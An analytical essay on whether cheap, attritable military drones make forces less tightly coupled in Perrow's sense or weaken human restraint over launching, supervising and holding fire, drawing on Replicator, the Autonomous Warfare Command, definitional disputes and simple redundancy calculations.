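# Attritable drones: do tolerated losses loosen coupling or weaken human restraint?

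## Tight coupling, slack and human restraint

Attritable drones are uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that a force hopes to reuse but buys cheaply enough to plan for losing many of them. Their main attraction is mass, because large numbers of units can work together without depending on any one of them. Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary who announced the Replicator drone programme in 2023, also stressed that such systems put fewer people in the line of fire (quoted in Hinote and Ryan 2024). Analysts disagree about how tolerating losses affects a force's safety. Some expect plentiful spares to make the force more forgiving of failure, an idea with roots in the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Others worry that people may be less careful with machines they do not mind losing, which would weaken restraint, meaning human choices not to launch,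 to keep watching, or to stop an attack that could go ahead.

### Ten drones out of fifty

Suppose a commander sends fifty cheap armed drones to search a road network for mobile missile launchers. Jamming and gunfire bring down ten. The other forty spread out to cover the gaps, and the search continues but takes a little longer. If the commander had sent one expensive aircraft and lost it, the search would have ended.

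Losing a fifth of the force is a low loss rate by current standards. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that first-person-view attack drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, have success rates of 10% to 50%, and that most never reach their objectives, chiefly because of electronic interference. These drones are strictly expendable, since they are meant to fly only once. *Weaponized Skies and Seas* (Laird, 2026) considers a swarm that can lose up to 90% of its members and still succeed, and concludes that attrition then becomes "an accepted design feature".

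An accident theorist would find this reassuring, because the ten failures caused no others and nobody had to improvise a rescue in a hurry. The force had slack, meaning spare time, units or people that can absorb a failure before it spreads. Its drones were also substitutable, so one could take over another's stretch of road.

Someone concerned with restraint would notice that the commander and the operators did not agonise over the launch, since the plan already allowed for the losses, and did not call the force back to find out why ten drones had been lost. If a pilot's life had been at stake, a senior officer would probably have asked whether the search was worth the risk, and would have followed it closely. Forty armed drones are still over the roads, and it is unclear how many of them anyone is watching.

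### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which much of a reactor core melted. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled that while writing a position paper on the accident, he decided early on that it was explained by the organisation's complexity and the tight connections between its processes. He developed the idea into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984).

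Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, describes four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them easily, but together they produced a condition that the designers had not imagined. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training and cut back the high-pressure injection of water, which made matters worse. About two hours in, a new arrival had an insight that the people already there had missed. Perrow thought the whole core could have melted without it.

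Perrow generalised from this case along two axes. The first is interactive complexity, which is how readily parts of a system affect one another in ways nobody planned or can see. A chemical plant scores high because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in the first can turn up somewhere unexpected. Linear systems such as an assembly line score low because a fault in the middle does not interact strangely with a fault near the end. Perrow listed "common-mode connections", where several parts depend on the same thing, among the marks of complexity. Fifty drones running the same software have such a connection, so they could suffer a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misdirects many units at once.

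The second axis is coupling. Perrow took the word from engineering, where tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (his book, quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*). In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little chance to delay it or substitute something else. Loosely coupled systems can absorb a failure without becoming unstable.

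Crossing the axes gives a chart with four quadrants:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: engineers can understand the failure but cannot isolate it | A nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread fast |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line: a fault is visible, and work can wait | A university: surprises are common, but staff can find substitutes and reverse mistakes |

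Perrow's chart also places military early warning with nuclear plants, and "military adventures" with universities, as complex but loosely coupled. The theory therefore does not assume that everything an army does is tightly coupled.

The dangerous quadrant combines complexity with tight coupling. Complexity lets small failures interact in ways that operators do not at first understand, and tight coupling brings on the consequences before they have worked out what is happening. A baffling problem at a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, mostly causes delay. Problems at a dam develop quickly, but they are not baffling. When a system has both properties, investigators can list every failure that contributed to an accident and still find none that would have caused it alone.

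Perrow began the book with a more everyday example, retold in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for practitioners. On the morning of a job interview, the coffee pot cracks, the car keys get locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the buses are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and has a backup, but the backups fail together, so the candidate misses the interview.

Perrow called such events system accidents, or normal accidents. They are "normal" in the sense that the design makes them inescapable, though they may be quite rare. Component failure accidents, in which something broke or somebody erred in a way that people could have foreseen, are far more common. Two military cases in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, show the difference. In 1979 US missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after someone inserted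 training-tape data just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, a coincidence that nobody could reasonably have predicted. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error had built up while the computer ran for too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a fix, so *Machine Failing* concludes that this was not a normal accident, even though the system was complex and tightly coupled.

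The distinction matters for drones because the two types call for different remedies. Better maintenance and faster software fixes deal with component failures. Perrow thought that trying harder was not enough to deal with system accidents, partly because tight coupling and complexity require different people to make decisions. Tight coupling favours central authority, since events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole, while complexity favours the people nearest the fault, since only they can make sense of it. Perrow saw no clear way for an organisation to centralise and delegate authority at once.

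### Signs of tight coupling

Perrow gave six indicators of how tightly a system is coupled. Each can be phrased as a question about what people could do when something fails.

1. **Delay.** Can the process wait? Air traffic controllers keep ample distance between aircraft, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. In a tightly coupled process, waiting is impossible.
2. **Sequence.** Can the steps come in a different order? University students can rearrange many of their courses. Where coupling is tight, step B must follow step A.
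3. **Method.** Is there more than one way to reach the goal? A student can master the same material by several paths. A tightly coupled system offers one.
4. **Slack.** Are there spare supplies, equipment and people? The people are easy to forget. Perrow described a reinsurance company that cut its staff of property inspectors until those who remained lacked the time to rate risks properly.
5. **Buffers and redundancies.** Where do the safeguards come from? In a tightly coupled system people have only the safeguards that the designers built in. In a loosely coupled one they can also find others on the spot.
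6. **Substitutions.** Can something else fill the gap? A university that loses a dean can appoint another. In a tightly coupled system the only substitutes are the few that the designers provided for.

The last two indicators are less obvious than the rest, because a tightly coupled system may have many backups. A nuclear plant does, but it lacks room for a backup that nobody thought of in advance.

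Perrow also argued that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this point compelling, though they consider his theory too pessimistic overall. Their example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Because of Perrow's point about risk-taking, the theory behind the case for spares already includes a version of the worry that tolerated losses weaken human restraint.

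Perrow had more faith in dividing a system up. In a network of modules, he wrote, designers expect some parts to fail and keep a failure in one module from spreading to the others. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended splitting risky systems into units with monitored links between them, and accepted that this would make them less efficient. That loss of efficiency explains why tight coupling persists. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving but far less efficient than American ones.

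The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Many computers failed when the date changed to 2000, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that systems can be tightly coupled internally but loosely coupled to one another. A drone, a group of fifty drones and the command that directs them may therefore each belong in a different place on the chart.

### The high-reliability objection

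High-reliability researchers, who studied organisations such as the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, object that good organisation can prevent these accidents even when the technology is complex and tightly coupled. According to *Machine Failing*, they credit deference to experienced operators, steady learning from failures, and structures that let authority move between the centre and the front line as needed.

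Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in those studies were not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay, divert or cancel flights in bad weather. In war, speed and the larger operation compete with safety, and crews lose much of that freedom. If the reply is right, the carriers show that loosely coupled systems can be safe, which Perrow never denied. The organisational advice may still be sound, but it depends on people trying to learn from each failure, and a commander who expected to lose ten drones has less reason to ask what happened to them.

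### Three decisions to hold back

"Restraint" covers several choices, which different people make at different moments. Three of them matter here.

The first is the decision to launch, which belongs to commanders and, in larger matters, to political leaders. James Giordano and John Bitterman of the US National Defense University, in Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), argue that the more disposable a capability looks, the more readily leaders may commit it to operations whose long-term consequences they have not thought through. They also expect operators and commanders to grow less sensitive to losses that the design anticipates. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ask in *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* whether lowering the risk to an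 attacker's own personnel makes conflict more likely or increases the number of strikes. That question applies to every uncrewed aircraft, including very expensive ones. The worry about attritable drones also assumes that a low price weakens restraint beyond what removing the crew has already done.

The second decision is how closely to supervise a drone once it is in the air. Most attritable drones in use still need at least one operator each. In *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Richard Drake argues that large numbers of drones become usable only when one person can direct many of them. The operator would set objectives and limits, such as an area to search or a track to investigate, and software would handle routine navigation and coordination. The operator would still authorise engagements. Drake presents this as an advance because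 human attention limits how many drones can be used. Somebody would still have to decide how many drones each operator should supervise at once.

The third and last decision, made once a drone has found a target and could attack, is whether to hold fire. A hold-fire check allows a person or a built-in rule to stop the strike, for instance by requiring an operator to confirm the target. Giordano and Bitterman see a risk that responsibility will become diffused at this stage, as commanders try to keep positive control over thousands of weapons at once.

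The three decisions can vary independently, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other two. An air force might launch drones readily but still require a person to approve every shot, or launch them rarely but then let them operate with almost no supervision.

### The two arguments

The military premises of the case for looser coupling come largely from Scharre's *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015). Scharre was writing there about combat power, and applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in later work. He proposed replacing the survivability of each platform with "swarm resiliency", so that a force weakens gradually as it loses units.

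**The loosening claim**

1. A system is less tightly coupled the more slack it has and the more easily one part can take over from another.
2. An attritable force has more units than it needs at any one moment, and can replace those it loses.
3. Its units can take over one another's tasks, and its plans allow for losses, so the failure of one does not force a sudden change on the rest.
4. Therefore a single failure spreads less easily in an attritable force than in one built around a few expensive platforms, and the force as a whole is less tightly coupled.

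Drake states the second premise as a condition, that "cheap enough to lose" works only if a force has the stockpiles, spares, repair capacity and factories to rebuild itself.

The opposing argument also starts from the drones' low price, but considers how it affects people. Much of its reasoning about launches comes from Giordano and Bitterman. Its point about attention is that one operator controlling many drones has less attention to give each.

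**The restraint claim**

1. The prospect of losing something valuable is one of the things that make people hesitate before launching a weapon, watch it closely and call it back when in doubt.
2. Attritable drones are valuable to their owners only in quantity, so the prospect of losing any one of them carries little weight.
3. A low price also allows larger numbers, and larger numbers leave each operator less attention for each drone.
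4. No other check automatically grows stronger to make up for the difference.
5. Therefore commanders will launch attritable drones more widely, and operators will watch them less closely and hold them back less often, than they would with costlier ones.

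## What "attritable" means in defence policy

Both claims assume that a force can tolerate losing its drones, and the loosening claim also assumes that it can replace them. Calling a drone "attritable" does not settle whether it meets those conditions, because American officials and legislators have applied the word both to weapons that fly once and explode and to some of the largest uncrewed aircraft.

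### Attritable, expendable and reusable

Official descriptions of "attritable" focus on risk. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, describes attritable systems as relatively cheap ones that the Defense Department is more willing to risk losing. In *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address*, Clark (2024) says the drones' low cost allows commanders "to tolerate a higher degree of risk in employing them". The War Zone (2023), a defence news site, adds that an attritable aircraft must be capable enough to be worth sending on a dangerous mission, as well as cheap enough to lose. Drones that lack this capability cannot replace lost ones, however many a force owns.

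Attritable drones, which a force hopes to recover but can do without, fall between expendable drones and fully reusable aircraft. An expendable drone makes one flight, and a successful attack destroys it. The owner of a fully reusable aircraft, such as the Reaper drones that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, plans to use it again.

People often treat "attritable" and "expendable" as synonyms. *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023), for example, refers to "attritable," or expendable, weapons. The Pentagon encouraged this confusion by choosing both single-use and reusable systems for Replicator. The Congressional Research Service's list of systems the Pentagon confirmed includes the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it. It also includes the Ghost-X and the C-100, small aircraft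 that can land and fly again.

### Why the Air Force prefers "affordable mass"

The US Air Force plans to buy uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its fighters. It has moved away from describing them as attritable, a change in vocabulary that had begun by 2021. According to The War Zone, the word implies that the Air Force is more willing to lose the aircraft than it might be in a real operation. The War Zone's *‘Affordable Mass’ Concept Driving Air Force’s New Advanced Drone Initiative* (2023) reports that Major General R. Scott Jobe, who was helping to plan the purchase, called it a "misconception" that the drones would necessarily be attritable.

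Price explains much of the reluctance. Breaking Defense's *CCA fighter wingmen drones won’t be ‘attritable,’ despite ‘common misconception’* reports that the Air Force wanted the jets to cost a "fraction" of the price of an F-35 fighter without being expendable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* reports estimates ranging from $5 million to $30 million each. The upper figure is about a third of the price of an F-35, so a jet can be relatively cheap and still be expensive to lose.

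The U.S. Air Force initially planned a high-end, stealthy aircraft for the second batch, but reconsidered after war games suggested that large numbers of simpler ones would be more useful in the Pacific. It still described its aim as "affordable mass" in April 2026, when it announced a partnership with the Netherlands on the jets.

The Air Force's phrase separates two things that "attritable" combines, how many aircraft a force can buy and how willing it is to lose them. The claim that tolerated losses loosen coupling depends mainly on numbers, because spare aircraft can replace a lost one even if its owner regrets the loss, while the claim that they weaken human restraint depends mainly on willingness. A large fleet of $10 million jets could therefore have plenty of slack even if its commanders remained fairly careful with each one.

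### A quadcopter, a one-way drone and a jet

A small first-person-view quadcopter can be expendable or attritable, depending on its mission. It is expendable when it carries an explosive and the pilot intends to crash it into a vehicle. If the pilot instead uses it to scout a trench or drop a grenade and then flies it home, it is attritable, even though the airframe and its price may be identical.

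LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, so under the definitions used here it is expendable. In Small Wars Journal, James Giordano and John Bitterman nevertheless use its price to estimate what a war fought with attritable platforms would cost. Production would cost $350 million a month if 10,000 were used monthly, and $7 billion if 200,000 were. Neither figure includes storage, transport, training or software updates.

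LUCAS has also been used in combat, though little about it is public. *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman's insiders' history of Replicator, reproduces a photograph of the drones at a base in the Middle East, where US Central Command had sent a squadron in late 2025 with the stated aim of strengthening deterrence. Giordano and Bitterman wrote in July 2026 that US forces had recently used LUCAS against Iranian targets. They mention this only in passing, to introduce the price, and do not say how many drones flew, what they hit or who approved the strikes. This evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that the United States has used a cheap one-way drone against Iran, but it does not show whether the low price made anyone more willing to order the attack.

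The design of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet built by Kratos, comes closest to the attritable ideal. It can return from a mission, and the Air Force has used it to test ideas for aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters into heavily defended airspace. Klare reported in 2023 that it had flown autonomously in simulated combat missions under close human supervision, and that later tests were planned to give it more autonomy.

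The cost of a jet of this kind makes it an awkward fit for the definition. At estimated prices, one of the Air Force's planned wingmen would cost as much as roughly 140 to 860 LUCAS drones. A commander with hundreds in reserve and a factory producing more might accept losing several in a day, but would value each one highly if there were only six.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

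Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, in a speech to a defence industry conference in Washington. She argued that China's greatest military advantage was its mass of ships, missiles and people. The United States would answer with mass of its own, adding platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to the large and expensive ones it already had. The goal was to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in several domains such as air and sea.

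According to The War Zone's account of the speech, Hicks also made two promises that bear on control. The systems would let the lowest levels of the force innovate, and would keep working as a distributed network even when an enemy had degraded or cut their communications. The second promise is a good argument for resilience, since a force that stops whenever its radio links fail is tightly coupled to them. It also means some drones would keep operating while their headquarters could not reach them.

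Hicks gave more details in a second speech on 6 September. In the U.S. Department of Defense's official account, *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she imagines satellites so numerous that an enemy could not eliminate or degrade them all. She also addressed the fear of uncontrolled weapons. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted her as saying, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop." Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force.

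A commander can be responsible in this sense while supervising very little. A commander who launches fifty drones with instructions to attack any missile launcher they find is responsible for every strike, even if nobody watches most of them. Hicks's assurance rules out strikes for which no human is answerable, but leaves open whether a human must be watching, or able to intervene, when the drone attacks.

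Replicator appears to have fallen well short of its numerical goal by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service, citing one former defence official, reports that the department had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Its source is an August panel discussion, the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), whose speakers included T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme's first phase. Hicks and Sherman quote a former military official who gave the same estimate in public that month and added that thousands more systems were on contract when he left in June. These may well be the same remarks, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation. However, DefenseScoop (2025) attributed a similar figure to several current and former officials.

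The shortfall matters for the loosening claim, which assumes that a force already has more units than it needs. An order for thousands of drones provides no slack until they arrive. Hicks and Sherman had both left the Pentagon by the end of August 2025, and say they do not know whether the programme met its target by that date or, if it did not, what went wrong. They think it may have met the target in the following months.

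Funding for Replicator's work grew even as the name fell out of use. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within US Special Operations Command, but the programme's second phase, on defences against small drones, had already gone to a separate task force under an August 2025 memo. According to Trimble's *Pentagon’s Little-known DAWG Fetches $54.6B In Spending Plan*, the Warfare Group started with about $225 million, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027.

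Its director, Major General Steven Marks, described its work to the Senate Armed Services Committee in a March 2026 written statement, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*. Marks (2026) said the group's mission was to match what operators need with new technology and industrial capacity. His main example was Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones, trains its own operators and develops its own tactics. He thought Russia's advantage came from organising people around the technology as well as from owning it.

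Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took that reasoning further on 30 September 2026, when he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare for the command, and creating it in full requires legislation.

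The team's leaders set out their timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- **4 December 2026:** send implementation guidance to the armed forces, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress on the powers the command would need.
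- **7 January 2027:** nominate its first permanent commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operational capability.

If Congress does not act in time, the memo adds, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already holds.

The memo also announced approval of the command's mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to quickly build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". These should deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". A force wins the cost exchange when its opponent has to spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost, for instance by firing an expensive interceptor missile at it. The mission does not use the word "attritable", but the logic is the same, since a force can only win such an exchange by sending drones it is prepared to lose.

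### Accepted losses and unspecified supervision

From 2023 to 2026, American officials consistently wanted commanders to accept more risk to machines, partly because this would expose fewer people to danger. The Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated the Replicator programme, adds in its statement *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) that attritable systems cost less and are quicker to improve.

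Their public statements are much vaguer about how people would supervise the drones in use. The Defense Innovation Unit's statement does not mention supervision. Marks promised "trained, proficient operators" and said his experts were testing the technology to find its limits, but did not say how many drones one operator might direct or when an operator would have to confirm a target. The mission in the November memo covers building and sustaining drones and using them for combat power, but does not mention monitoring or recalling them.

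The Congressional Research Service has noticed part of this gap. In January 2026 it said the number and training of people needed to operate thousands of uncrewed systems was still an open issue. It also asked whether the Pentagon would carry out Replicator in line with its ethical principles and its policy on autonomous weapons.

Some of the silence is deliberate. Hicks and Sherman explain that they disclosed as little as possible to keep details from China, and that the programme had its own classification guide by spring 2024. Classified plans may contain detailed rules on supervision. The second group of Replicator purchases also particularly emphasised software for communications, command and control, which could help operators keep track of many drones at once but could equally let fewer operators launch more of them. The public record therefore gives the restraint claim only modest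 support. Officials have told commanders to worry less about losing machines, and have not said publicly what should replace that worry as a reason for supervising the drones.

### A word without an official definition

The dispute over the term began inside Replicator. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the first meeting of its senior steering group, in September 2023, one military service leader asked for a clear definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with the service's other modernisation priorities. The request suggests that money was at stake as well as clarity, because a definition could determine which aircraft qualified for the new programme and which began to look too expensive.

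The following spring, legislators took up the complaint and asked the Department of Defense for a definition, as DiNardo (2024) reported on 13 May 2024 in *DOD tasked with defining use of 'attritable UAS'*. The House Armed Services Committee wrote in its *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024) that the department's use of "attritable unmanned aircraft system" "remains ambiguous". The committee accepted that a drone might count as expendable in one situation and attritable in another, and that weight was a poor guide because aircraft of the same size can carry very different sensors and weapons.

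The committee nevertheless asked the defence secretary to brief it by 1 December 2024 on the dollar cost per aircraft that each service considered "attritable" in each of the Pentagon's five size groups. The services could give ranges to allow for different equipment and situations.

A price limit would have made budgets easier to check, but it would not have settled the harder question of which losses a force can tolerate. The loss of a $35,000 drone is hard to tolerate if the drone relies on a scarce chip and the factory can build only a few each month. A commander would also still have to judge how much risk to take on a particular day.

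The House Armed Services Committee has since used the word in its text for the fiscal 2027 bill, where a section title refers to "low-cost and attritable" aircraft in Groups 4 and 5, the two largest size classes. Giordano and Bitterman wrote in July 2026 that the term still had no definition in statute, regulation or formal Pentagon policy.

### Giordano and Bitterman's seven levels

Giordano and Bitterman define attritable systems as platforms and payloads designed to do their missions and "return, when possible". Under this definition, their loss is acceptable, both militarily and economically, because industry can replace them as fast as combat uses them up. A low price helps but is not enough. They also count as part of the loss what an enemy could learn from a captured drone, including its software, sensors and methods of collecting intelligence, which may be worth far more than the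 hardware.

This is close to the sense of "attritable" used here, but with a stricter test of replaceability. It also makes the category depend on circumstances. A drone that is attritable at the start of a war could stop being attritable after an enemy bombs the factory that makes it, even if the drone itself is unchanged.

They then grade military equipment of every kind, from munitions to capital ships, by how much loss a force can tolerate:

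| Level | Name | Loss the force can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fully expendable | Total loss after one use, with no expectation of recovery |
| 2 | Low-value expendable | Routine loss, in high volumes |
| 3 | Medium expendable | Loss of more advanced systems, if replacements come quickly |
| 4 | Light attritable | Routine loss, with production able to surge despite disruption |
| 5 | Core attritable | Loss that replacement can match at the pace of combat |
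| 6 | Heavy attritable | Loss of higher-value systems, but only with strong mitigation |
| 7 | Sovereign imperative | None, because the asset is irreplaceable |

An explosive quadcopter would fit level 1 or 2, since it flies once and armies use it in huge numbers. LUCAS would probably fall at levels 1 to 3, and an uncrewed wingman jet at level 5 or 6. These placements are rough, and the overlap between the lowest levels suggests the scale needs sharper boundaries before procurement officials could rely on it.

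Officials would place a system by scoring it from 1 to 7 on twelve criteria and combining the weighted scores, so that no single factor, such as price, decided the result. The criteria include materials, supply chains, the speed of software updates, reusability, the risk of capture and lethality.

Giordano and Bitterman's warning about diffused responsibility applies to levels 4 to 6, where it may be unclear who should have stopped a mistaken attack. They point out that controlling thousands of weapons at once would be difficult, and that operators would also have to check for escalation while the software changed every few days instead of every few years. What an operator learned about a drone's behaviour last week might already be out of date.

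The warning starts at level 4, which is odd because its reasoning, if sound, should also cover the cheapest weapons. Large numbers and rapid updates are at least as likely among expendable drones, and the description of level 2 includes high volume.

The scoring system also addresses the problem less than the warning implies. Giordano and Bitterman say their framework forces officials to score ethical accountability and the burden of national-level approvals, but the closest of its twelve criteria is sensitivity to rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. None measures how many drones an operator must supervise or how quickly that operator could stop an attack. Two drones could therefore receive the same score even if a person watched one throughout its flight and nobody watched the other. Giordano and Bitterman present the criteria as a first draft and invite additions,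 so they or the Pentagon could fill this gap.

### The British tiers

Britain uses a simpler scheme. Giordano and Bitterman report that Britain's Defence Drone Strategy and the Royal Air Force's strategy for autonomous aircraft sort uncrewed systems into disposable, attritable and survivable tiers. NATO and the European Defence Agency also refer to cheap attritable platforms, but they still classify drones mainly by size, which is a weak guide to whether a force can tolerate losing one.

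The British tiers are coarser than the seven-level scale. "Disposable" roughly corresponds to the three expendable levels, and "attritable" to the three above them. The survivable tier matches level 7 less closely. A large surveillance drone might belong in that tier because its owner expects it to last, without being the irreplaceable national asset that level 7 describes.

The main advantage of the British scheme is that it has a separate term for single-use drones. Under it, LUCAS and the explosive quadcopter would be disposable, and the XQ-58 would be attritable. The Switchblade 600 would also be disposable, although the Pentagon bought it under a programme for attritable systems.

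## How spare drones can loosen coupling

The case for looser coupling depends on spare drones that can do one another's work. If a force has them, a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much protection they provide.

### Twelve cheap drones or one good aircraft

Suppose a mission succeeds if at least four drones reach a stretch of coast and photograph it, and each drone independently has an even chance of getting there. A commander who sends four needs all of them to arrive, which happens about 6% of the time. A commander who sends twelve succeeds about 93% of the time. One expensive aircraft that can do the job alone, and survives nine flights in ten, succeeds 90% of the time.

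The 93% chance of success comes from a binomial calculation. Each drone either survives or does not, so the twelve have 4,096 (2^12) possible combinations of outcomes, all equally likely. The mission fails if three or fewer drones survive. None survives in one combination, exactly one survives in 12, two survive in 66, and three survive in 220. That makes 299 failures in 4,096, or about 7%.

The twelve drones and the aircraft have almost the same chance of success at the outset. They differ in what happens to that chance once the enemy shoots something down:

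| Force sent | Chance of success at launch | Chance after one known loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 drones | 6% | 0% |
| 8 drones | 64% | 50% |
| 12 drones | 93% | 89% |
| 16 drones | 99% | 98% |
| 1 expensive aircraft | 90% | 0% |

The last column roughly measures coupling. Losing one aircraft means a drop of about four percentage points with twelve drones, but it ends the mission with four drones or the single aircraft.

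This protection uses up a lot of drones. If each of twelve drones has an even chance of being lost, six are lost per mission on average, compared with one crewed aircraft every ten missions. Counting only hardware, the drones are cheaper only if each costs less than a sixtieth as much as the aircraft. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of a RAND report on artificial intelligence and warfare, prices an F-35 at about $80 million. A sixtieth of that is about $1.3 million, well below even the lowest estimate for the US Air Force's planned wingman jets.

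The result also depends on each drone's chance of survival. If better air defences cut it from 50% to 30%, twelve drones succeed only about half the time. Such shifts happen within a year of war. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe how Russia escalated its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed drones to intercept them. The calculation assumes that the drones fail independently, which would not be true in a common-cause failure.

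### What the spares change

Interchangeable drones loosen a force's coupling by most of Perrow's indicators, the simplest of which is slack. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) considers four drones carrying a load. If each can lift exactly a quarter of it, losing one leaves 75% of the lift they need, and the rest must land. If each can lift 35%, the remaining three can lift 105% and fly on, though a second loss would bring them down.

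Extra drones add no slack if a plan uses them all. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) models drones surveying a dangerous area from nine viewing points. Every square of the map carried some risk of losing a drone. The drones had no radio contact, so information counted only if a drone carried it home.

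They compared three plans. In the first, the drones divided the nine viewing points among themselves, which is quick but requires all of them to return. In the second, every drone visited all nine points in a different order, so a single survivor was enough. In the third, the drones divided the points, then the survivors went out again to cover any that were missing.

| Drones sent | Work divided, all must return | Each covers everything, one must return | Work divided, survivors sent again (simulated) |
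|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 68% | 98% | 98% |
| 7 | 64% | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Under the first plan, each additional drone made failure more likely, because each carried something no other drone had. A force organised this way is tightly coupled even if its drones are cheap. Whether spare drones loosen coupling therefore depends on how commanders divide the work as well as on what they buy, and pressure to finish quickly encourages them to choose the first, more fragile plan.

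In their model, Gaiewski and colleagues varied the drones' routes so that one ambush or storm would not catch them all. But every drone still took the same path between any two viewing points, which an observant enemy could learn. Varied routes also require spare range. *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, published by the US naval policy forum CIMSEC, says Russia's Shahed-type drones can reach all of Ukraine by several routes. A similar drone launched from Guam would be near the limit of its range and would have to fly almost straight at its target.

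Spare drones can also loosen coupling by giving commanders alternative methods. In his 2023 testimony to Congress on Replicator, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that cheap uncrewed systems could multiply the "effects chains" available to a commander. An effects chain is a combination of sensor, decision-maker and weapon. If jamming breaks one, the commander can assemble another from the parts that still work. Clark thought this adaptability was more valuable than mass, because China can field targets near its own coast more cheaply than the United States can hit them.

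Substitution is easiest when the drones are identical. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) simulates four drones collecting data from groups of ground sensors. One drone drops out halfway through. Its sensors rise in priority the longer they go without a visit, and the other three drones take them over before any sensor goes unvisited for too long. The simulation gives the scheduling software immediate notice of which drone has failed, which is an optimistic assumption for a battlefield.

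*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) points out that a mixed group can lose a whole capability when one specialist fails. But mixed groups also allow the kind of improvised substitution that Perrow associated with loose coupling. The review describes a team that lost its flying scouts in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The team's four-legged robots, which carried different sensors, partly made up for the loss.

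Spare drones help least with delay. They do let a commander abandon a sector and search it tomorrow, or search the sectors in a different order. The third plan in the survey model relies on this freedom, and it loses fewer drones than sending every drone everywhere. In tests on slightly altered maps, it lost fewer than one on average, against roughly two or three. However, in the model, recharging and reprogramming take no time and the enemy does not strengthen its defences between flights. Spare drones also give a commander no extra time to strike a missile launcher that is about to drive away.

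### The RAND targeting mesh

The most developed military version of the argument concerns the Taiwan Strait. Clinton Hinote, then a US Air Force lieutenant general working on how to project air power in the Pacific, ran simulations with researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. Andrew Hoehn and Thom Shanker describe them in RAND's *Can Cheap Drones Be the Answer to Tensions in the Taiwan Strait?* (2023). Many small drones, costing around $500,000 each, would watch for an invasion fleet, share what they saw with one another, and pass targets to the aircraft, ships and submarines that carried the weapons. The network would remain if China destroyed one of the drones.

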